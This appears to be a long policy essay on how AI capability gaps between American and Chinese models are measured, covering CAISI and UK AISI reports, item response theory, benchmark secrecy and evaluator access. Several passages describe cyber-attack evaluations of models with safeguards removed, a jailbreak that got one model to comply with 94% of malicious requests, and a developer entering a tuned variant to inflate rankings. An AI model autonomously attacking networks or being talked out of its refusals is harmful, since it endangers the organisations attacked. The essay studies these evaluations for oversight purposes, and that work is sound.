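A lag in months is how long ago the leading group of models was as good as the trailing group is now. Although it is the easiest figure to use in a speech, it is probably the hardest to define. The trends report put open-source models four months behind closed ones on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and up to eight months behind on METR's task lengths. To explain the difference, the institute suggested that developers who are behind may concentrate on well-known tests like those in the index, or that open models may be worse at long tasks.

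Finally, a measuring body can report whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, meaning a level of ability that would justify some precaution. This is the most useful result for a law, because a law either applies or doesn't. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

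Whether Kimi K3 crossed the threshold depends on whether a model must succeed once or most of the time. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help, once someone had given it access. They also warned that their test network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A lawmaker who wanted to write "able to attack a company network" into a bill would first have to decide how often the model must succeed, what access it starts with, how well the network is defended, and whether setting off alarms counts against it.

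### Eight months behind on nine tests

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's own test results put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, and reported a lag of eight months.

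CAISI's evaluators gave the models nine tests in five fields. Four of the tests call for explanation:

- **CTF-Archive-Diamond** consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises.
- **PortBench** asks a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. CAISI built it and keeps it private.
- **ARC-AGI-2** tests abstract reasoning. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of questions from the ARC Prize Foundation, which a few outsiders may have seen.
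- **SWE-Bench Verified** asks a model to fix real faults in public software.

The other five cover science and competition mathematics.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
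| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All fields | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 matter because DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on their questions. Developers often train on public tests, deliberately or because the questions are widely available online, and the scores then partly reflect memorization. CAISI's private test set guards against this, but readers must trust a test they cannot see.

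CAISI judged DeepSeek to resemble GPT-5, but its table of scores leaves GPT-5 out. The table compares DeepSeek with two stronger American models and with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 749 overall. CAISI placed all of these models, including GPT-5, on a common scale by combining results from 16 tests and 35 models. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with only one of the nine tests, counted for a fifth of the total, as did mathematics, with three.

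CAISI also compared costs. It looked for an American model that did not cost much more per word than DeepSeek or do much worse on public tests, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then calculated what each model cost to run on the tasks both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out PortBench, because its cost method could not handle the scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems. The cost comparison therefore covers only public tests, where DeepSeek does best. But CAISI compared DeepSeek with one of the cheapest American models, so a company deciding whether to replace Opus 4.6 with DeepSeek would learn little from the result.

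### From test scores to months

Measuring a lag in months requires a scale for comparing models of different ages, even if they took different tests. CAISI builds one with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for people. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale, so that a student who gets hard questions right can rank above one who gets the same number of easy questions right.

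CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese open-weight model, explains the method. It uses the simplest version of this general formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model completes a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty, measured in the same units as ability. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. P is one half when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability exceeds it.

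CAISI sets a to 1 for every task because this version is simple and predicts results well. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models completed which tasks. CAISI had run DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the capture-the-flag exercises, so it used the fitted statistical model to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

An invented example shows how scores become months. Let every task have a = 1 and b = 0. The formula, turned round, then gives a model's ability from its success rate:

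θ = ln(P / (1 − P))

A leading model that completes 70% of the tasks has an ability of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A follower that completes 50% has an ability of ln(0.5/0.5), or 0. If the best models have been improving by 1.3 units a year, they passed the follower's level about 7.8 months ago (0.85/1.3 years).

Suppose the evaluators change the mix of tests. The leader still completes 70%, but the follower completes 60%, so its ability rises to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap shrinks to 0.44 units and the lag to about 4.1 months, although neither model has changed. To produce this result, the evaluators would have to add tasks of a kind that the follower is good at, such as mathematics in DeepSeek's case. Adding easier tasks would not be enough, because the method would give those tasks a lower b.

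The lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve. If they improved by 2.6 units a year, the original gap of 0.85 would be a lag of 3.9 months. A follower can fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same, and politicians who quote only the months would miss this change.

CAISI reports models' abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of completing a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives it about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

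Statisticians have reasons to be cautious about using the method on AI. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools come from human testing, which usually involves more test-takers and far fewer questions than AI testing does. AI models' abilities may also fall into clusters instead of spreading out as students' abilities tend to. CAISI had only 35 models as test-takers.

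Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of ability only if one has a theory of what ability is, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. In versions of item response theory that estimate a separate discrimination parameter, a, for each task, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates, because failing a highly discriminating task lowers the estimate more. CAISI avoids this by assuming that all tasks are equally discriminating. Jo and Wilson also note that item response theory treats mistakes as random, whereas an AI model may fail consistently because of how a question is worded.

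In calculating an overall score, CAISI also assumes that one number can describe a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matches the leaders in mathematics but is far behind them in hacking, so its score of 800 averages two quite different abilities. Lambert (2026) complains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that people who treat the gap as a single distance lose sight of which abilities the models have. CAISI partly addressed this problem in July by calculating a separate scale for hacking.

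### Objections to the eight-month figure

Brand and Lambert (2026) made the most specific criticism two weeks after the report, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They traced DeepSeek's low score to three of the nine tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI had estimated part of the result; PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI can see; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI had scored differently from the public rankings.

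CAISI's own table supports them. On those three tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. On the other six, DeepSeek averages 88% and Opus 87%. Anyone who removed the three tests would conclude that the Chinese model had caught up with an American model released two months earlier, as DeepSeek claimed.

That doesn't make the three tests wrong, because hard tests will always account for most of the gap between strong models. Both models score above 90% on all the mathematics tests, so those tests can't show which model is better. Two of the three are also the tests that DeepSeek was least able to prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis, compared results on public and private tests and found that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This supports CAISI's decision to include private tests.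 The difference between public and private tests cannot explain DeepSeek's low hacking score, because CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public. DeepSeek is probably weaker at hacking itself.

Brand and Lambert also objected to the harness. CAISI ran the models in a simple program with a fixed budget, while programmers use much more elaborate software that developers train their models to work with. Brand and Lambert argued that simple harnesses lead evaluators to conclude that models cannot yet move an application to another programming language, although someone had already used AI to do this with Bun, a large software tool. But CAISI gave all its models the same harness and similar budgets, so the simple program would distort the lag only if it held DeepSeek back more than its rivals. According to the newsletter, Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks open models are closer to the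 frontier than Lambert does.

There is also a dispute over whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI had found a widening gap, noted that the gap was steady on the Artificial Analysis index, and remarked that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Brand and Lambert read the report the same way. Both seem to have taken the widening from CAISI's chart, on which the American and Chinese trend lines move apart. In the text, CAISI claimed only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. The widening gap and the eight-month lead could both be correct, since a gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

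CAISI does not seem to have replied to its critics publicly, but its report addresses some of their objections in advance. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It checked its installation of the model by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also promised to publish a full description of PortBench and a longer account of its method. These are good answers to a charge of cheating, but not to the charge that another reasonable set of tests would have given a different number. CAISI could only answer that by publishing the lag recalculated with each test left out in turn.

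CAISI has already changed its set of tests. For its July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it added ExploitBench, in which models attack the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It no longer listed any test of abstract reasoning. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Newspapers could fairly report that the Chinese lag had fallen from eight months to six. Part of that fall may come from dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which Chinese models do worst, and part from a better Chinese model. CAISI could separate the two effects by scoring both models on both sets of tests, as the Unemployment Unit did when it continued the old British count.

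Private measurers also change their methods. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that Chinese models had slipped slightly further behind on the tests it added. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Such a change can be politically useful to someone even if nobody intended any harm.

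### Estimates that conflict and estimates that don't

People who want a different answer from CAISI's have plenty to choose from.

| Estimate | Who is behind | What the figure covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind American models | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, behind American models | Four fields | About 6 months, from the release dates |
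| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, behind American models | Hacking | About 4 months, from the release dates |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, behind closed ones | An index of many tests | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, behind closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
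| Stanford, 2026 | Best Chinese model, behind the best American one | Users' preferences | 2.7% |

The figure in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* looks the most different from CAISI's but conflicts with it the least. It comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the best American model's rating was 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model's. The ratings reflect which answers people liked, and many everyday questions are easy enough for either model to answer well.

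The percentage gap between two ratings means very little, because a rating scale of this kind has no natural zero. Suppose two models have ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, a gap of 2.7%. On a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds, voters should prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters' preferences would be the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. A casual reader would take that to mean near equality, but would take a gap of eight months to mean a comfortable lead.

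The reaction to Kimi K3 showed how easily people confuse the two kinds of figure. When Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's contest for designing the visible part of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had upset American policymakers, who had been reassured by estimates that the US was six to twelve months ahead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint hacking test, in which Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading models. On the hardest kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target computer, it succeeded in none of 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. The two results are compatible because web design and hacking are different skills.

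Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking agree quite well. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later model compared with later rivals. The sources may have used some of the same public tests, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent confirmations, but it would be hard to argue from any of them that the lag is as short as one month or as long as twelve.

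CAISI's overall estimate of an eight-month lag conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones and CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but these comparisons are nearly the same in practice because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. Both organisations also use item response theory. Some of the difference arises because Epoch AI averages over several months, while CAISI's figure is for one model. The rest probably comes from the choice and weighting of tests. Brand and Lambert put the lag on Epoch AI's index at three to seven months since early 2025, so at its widest it was close to CAISI's estimate.

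Much of this disagreement does not matter for Reed and Marsh. Three months of testing would be shorter than every independent estimate of the lead given in months, though only slightly shorter than the lowest. Marsh would have to rely on DeepSeek's own results to argue that the tests would use up the lead. If Reed asked for six months, however, the argument would depend on whether they used Epoch AI's estimate of four months or CAISI's of eight, and both would have reason to dispute the abstract reasoning tests. They would do better to agree first on what they are afraid of. If it is Chinese hacking, they should use a hacking figure, and if it is American companies losing customers, Arena's votes may be more relevant than any of the lags.

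### Measuring a rival's models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and in particular to check whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censored their answers. CAISI published its first large report on DeepSeek that September. It found that the company's models were less capable than American ones and much easier to misuse. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

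A difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by a slanted choice of questions. The political test is easier to criticise, because CAISI asked both countries' models about the Chinese Communist Party's claims but had no matching test for claims that suit the US government. An evaluator can mark every answer fairly and still give a one-sided picture by asking only about one side's faults. An outsider who read the report alongside Lutnick's announcement could reasonably take the whole exercise for advertising.

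The later reports are better. In November 2025, CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot AI model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still trailed the leading American models but that China's AI industry was gaining depth. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro contains no political test, and it reverses an earlier finding on price. In 2025 CAISI had calculated that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek was usually cheaper. In July it reported that publicly available attacks had never hijacked GLM-5.2. Such findings are more believable because a department that promotes American AI gains nothing from them, just as Danish voters believed good news about the economy when it came from the opposition.

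Lutnick still uses the results as he did in 2025. After the joint test of Kimi K3, he posted that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited American innovators. The institutes had tested only its hacking and safeguards, called their results preliminary, and estimated its overall hacking ability from a single test of 41 tasks. A minister may boast about a favourable figure, as ministers do about employment, but if CAISI never corrects him, readers will assume it agrees.

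How neutral CAISI needs to be depends on who is meant to use its figures. It is unlikely to persuade the Chinese government, but it can do useful work without doing so. Reed and Marsh both live in a country that would rather not depend on Chinese AI, so a bias against DeepSeek would not obviously favour either of them, except when they argue about how much time there is for testing. A Brazilian ministry choosing between DeepSeek and an American supplier has more reason to worry, because CAISI's parent department wants the ministry to buy American. UK AISI's name on the Kimi K3 report helps a little, although Britain is a close American ally.

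The ministry could also check some of the work itself, because anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run seven of CAISI's nine tests, which are public. The ministry would need the owners' help to repeat the other two, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which are among the three tests on which DeepSeek was behind.

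## Getting access to the models and letting outsiders check the results

Outsiders can't check the leading American models as easily as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because their developers keep them on their own machines. To measure one before its release, an evaluator has to get access from the developer, and the terms of that access affect the score.

Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest hacking test, is a simulated company network that took the institute five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A model starts without a login and has to take over the administrator's account in the company's research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed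 every time.

### What an evaluator has to borrow

The evaluator needs access to a model before its release, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before customers use it and hospitals and banks have time to prepare.

The evaluator also needs a version without safeguards, which is what UK AISI used for Zero Energy. Even if the public only ever gets the version that refuses to hack, users sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, so a government needs to know what the model could do without them.

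Computing time matters more than it used to. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. If UK AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human helper could improve them.

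Finally, the evaluator needs the freedom to publish. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid the pharmacist Betty Dong to compare it with cheaper versions. She found that they worked equally well, but her contract let the company block publication, and she withdrew the paper in 1995, shortly before a leading journal was due to print it. The paper was not published until 1997. An evaluator's contract should give the developer a fixed number of days to correct errors and remove trade secrets, but should not let it block publication. NIST does not appear to have published CAISI's agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include these terms.

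### Permission and legal power

| | CAISI | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why developers cooperate | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act, backed by fines |
| Can it test before release? | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees | Its claim is weak until a model reaches the EU market |
| Does it get models without safeguards? | Often | For some tests | It can ask for technical access, including source code |
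| Who can block a test? | The developer or the White House | The developer or the White House | The White House, or a developer that stays out of Europe |

Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI's agreements cover early access, tests after release, work in classified settings and evaluators from other government agencies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the government has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The terms of voluntary agreements can therefore depend on who is Commerce Secretary as well as on the developer.

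UK AISI has also chosen persuasion. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. The institute also does research with some developers, and in December 2025 it expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind. This work helps its staff understand the models better, but it also gives the staff more to lose by publishing an embarrassing score.

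Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers that neither institute has. It can evaluate a general-purpose model if a developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the AI Act, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

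A legal power to require access is most useful when a developer does not want its models tested, and that developer's missing scores would also do the most damage to the record. But an unwilling developer can hand over only what the law requires and leave the evaluators to work out how to run it. A legislature could keep voluntary agreements for routine work and give its measuring body a legal right of access to use if those agreements fail.

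### The American request of September 2026

Even a developer willing to give testers access to a model may have to refuse. In early September 2026, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had been unable to test Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute as explaining that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

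Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross runs alongside his role at CAISI. A senior official explained that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the official's account only if US agencies had finished testing it first.

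Politico relied on two anonymous sources, but a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is less certain that the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. When it announced the model, it said only that it was working with the US government to widen access, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

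The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said his government had worked to "retain" early access, though ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost it. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under test, so it was unclear whether Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

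*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, but the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 for some weeks. By December the institute was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, so OpenAI at least was cooperating closely.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked by Bloomberg how long the arrangement would last, said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law would do little to make the arrangement more permanent. Even if Parliament required Anthropic to share its models, the US government could forbid the company to send them abroad, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June.

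If developers or a foreign government decide which models UK AISI sees, its scores may cover only the models they were willing to have tested. To keep these gaps from misleading people, UK AISI could publish a list of every frontier model it asked for, with the date it received each one or the reason it did not. Reed would then know that a quarter with no new results might reflect a refusal of access rather than a pause in progress.

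### Published questions and secret ones

An evaluator with full access still has to convince people that the test was fair. CAISI's private tests have already shown why this is difficult. Questions can leak into models' training data if they are published, but the public can't check them if they are kept secret.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the first half of this problem with a simple formula. In the notation used above for item response theory, where b is a question's difficulty and θ is ability, here that of the best models, it reads:

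d = φ(b − θ) × (1 − z)

The result, d, measures how well the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function φ is highest when the question's difficulty matches the best models' ability. The last term, z, is exposure, from 0 for a question no developer has seen to 1 for one that every model has effectively memorised. Suppose a question is perfectly matched to today's models and φ is 1. While the question is secret, d is also 1. If it leaks and z rises to 0.7, d falls to 0.3.

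The formula is an assumption about how tests wear out, and the paper does not estimate z for any real test. But it shows that secrecy only extends a test's useful life, because as models improve, θ passes b and even unleaked questions become too easy. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacements get steadily more expensive, because fewer and fewer experts can write questions that the best models fail. They recommend keeping the live questions secret but publishing the procedures, such as who writes the questions and how answers are marked.

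Procedures don't remove every reason for doubt. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's policy chief saying that the company had held the data back so that models could not have seen it. But Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen the questions, but a rival whose model does badly on them will ask whether Meta has.

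### Ways to check a secret test

Evaluators can publish questions after they stop using them. In 1981, after American testing companies had started showing students their marked papers, a Florida teenager named Daniel Lowen proved that the official answer to a geometry question on a national exam was wrong. The question asked how many faces a solid made by joining two pyramids would have. The examiners had missed that some of the faces would line up, and they had to raise the scores of roughly a quarter of a million students. Publishing old questions lets outsiders find such mistakes. Several years of old questions would also show whether an institute usually writes good tests, though not whether this year's test is good. Some hacking tasks will be too dangerous to publish even when they are too easy to be useful for testing.

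A cryptographic commitment lets an evaluator prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Altering one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Before testing, the evaluator adds random characters to the file containing the test, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents, and publishes the resulting string. When it retires the test, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the string and see whether it matches. If CAISI published a string for PortBench, its private programming test, critics could later confirm that it had used the same questions throughout.

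The string doesn't show whether the questions were fair. An evaluator could also publish strings for ten different tests and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result. It should therefore number the strings and eventually reveal the test behind each one, if necessary only to reviewers with security clearance.

Neither method shows which model was tested. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena's user rankings, where it came second. It turned out to be an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta had released to the public ranked far lower. A developer could fool an official evaluator the same way.

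*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a technical solution called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The developer never sees the questions, as it might if the evaluator sent them to the company's servers, and the evaluator never gets a copy of the model. The evaluator can also compare the sealed model with the one customers use to confirm that they are the same.

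CAISI began working on methods of this kind in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data without seeing it. These methods would be especially useful between countries that don't trust each other. But Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand a determined attack by a state, the kind of opponent such countries would worry about. The public would still have to trust the test questions.

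### Outside reviewers with security clearance

Some tests are too sensitive for any of these methods to satisfy the public. Under an executive order of June 2026, American security agencies use classified benchmarks to measure models' hacking ability. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the framework document or its metrics.

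The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to check the assessments. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work almost entirely for the government. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

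The proposal is practical because the centres already have secure buildings and staff who understand cybersecurity. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers, unlike a private verifier chosen and paid by Anthropic. If the NSA has set a threshold badly or misread a result, engineers from Lincoln Laboratory have a good chance of noticing.

It would do less for public trust, because the centres depend on the government instead. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the checkers. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centres that the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that relies on an agency for income may be slow to say that the agency's benchmark is wrong. If the review also stayed secret, Reed and Marsh would learn only that one part of the government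 had approved the work of another.

Who picks the reviewers can matter more than what they see. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, gave a group of outside experts known as Team B access to secret intelligence on the Soviet Union. Most of them already thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet power, and the group concluded that it was. Their findings soon reached the newspapers, and each side in the argument about Soviet strength then had its own experts to quote. Several of Team B's claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated.

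Congress could improve on the federation's plan by letting the leaders of each party choose one of the centres, or an equally qualified group of cleared scientists. Each party would then have reviewers it already trusts, which matters if Neil Levy is right. The reviewers could publish one unclassified page stating how many results they repeated, how many matched and whether they disagreed about anything. The page would be of little use to an attacker, and if the two groups disagreed, voters would learn something they couldn't otherwise find out.

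### A second laboratory

A second laboratory that repeats a test can show whether the result depends on how the first one ran it. Both need to use the same model and questions, and to record their scores before comparing them. If they compare scores earlier, the second laboratory may keep adjusting its settings until it gets the expected score.

The international network of government institutes has run joint tests since late 2024. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in different languages. In 2025 a larger group tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, on fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. The organisers mainly wanted to study testing methods and didn't intend to rank the models. Such work is useful preparation,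 because two institutes can't confirm each other's results until they know which small differences in settings change a score.

Such exercises are easy to organise with open models because no developer has to agree, but they leave the models of most concern untested. The American and British institutes came closer to providing the record needed in late 2024, when they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In a future exercise, three institutes could each have access to the same unreleased model for a week and publish their scores side by side. After the American request of September 2026, however, every institute outside the United States would need consent from the US government as well as the developer.

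Repeating a test also leaves some of its errors in place. UK AISI found that a wrongly configured router in Zero Energy had let the models impersonate computers inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. Another institute that reran the same test would repeat the mistake. To find out whether the models could have managed without that advantage, it would have to build its own network, and few institutes will do that often, given how long Zero Energy took. UK AISI disclosed the fault itself, which is a reason to take its other caveats seriously.

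### Argentina's other inflation rate

All these checks need somebody's permission. In Argentina, economists found a way to check an official figure without any.

Early in 2007, with prices rising and an election due later that year, President Néstor Kirchner's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of Argentina's consumer price index. Officials loyal to his commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, took control of the index. For years, the official inflation rate stayed at about 10% or lower, although shoppers could see prices rising much faster.

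Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist then studying at Harvard, wrote software that copied prices from a large supermarket's website every day. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his index rose about 20% a year on average, compared with about 8% for the government's official index.

Cavallo had collected supermarket prices online in the same way in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and there his indexes stayed close to the official ones, which suggests that supermarket websites can be a reasonable guide to a whole country's prices. The indexes diverged only in Argentina, where the government had removed its chief price statistician, so the official Argentine figure was almost certainly wrong. Cavallo and a colleague, Roberto Rigobon, later expanded the work into the Billion Prices Project at MIT.

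Private forecasters inside Argentina were easier to punish. In 2011 Moreno fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each, then about $120,000, for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom he couldn't fine for what they said in parliament, began announcing the average of the private estimates every month. Even Hugo Moyano, a union leader who supported the government, said he used supermarket prices to bargain over wages. In February 2013 Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund had censured for inaccurate data.

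The government fixed the official index only after Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. He suspended it and put the statistics office under Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy Moreno had fined. A new index followed in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. For nearly a decade, the outside figures had given unions, investors and foreign institutions something better to use, though they had not forced the government to tell the truth.

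### An independent series for AI

Cavallo had three advantages. Shops displayed their prices to everyone, he could test his method in countries with honest statistics, and he worked abroad, where Moreno couldn't fine him. An independent series on AI would need similar advantages.

The first condition mostly holds for models already on sale, because anyone can pay to use them, much as Cavallo could visit a supermarket's website. Epoch AI's index is the closest equivalent to Cavallo's. It could show within weeks of a release that an official claim about general ability was badly wrong, but it can't measure unreleased models or models with their safeguards removed, because the public has no access to either.

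METR can see more, but only when developers invite it, and its study of Anthropic was published without much of the evidence. A price index would have the same problem if each shop chose which shelves the price collector could see. METR's work is a valuable second opinion on claims by developers and governments, but it cannot be an independent series like Argentina's while developers can end it by withdrawing access.

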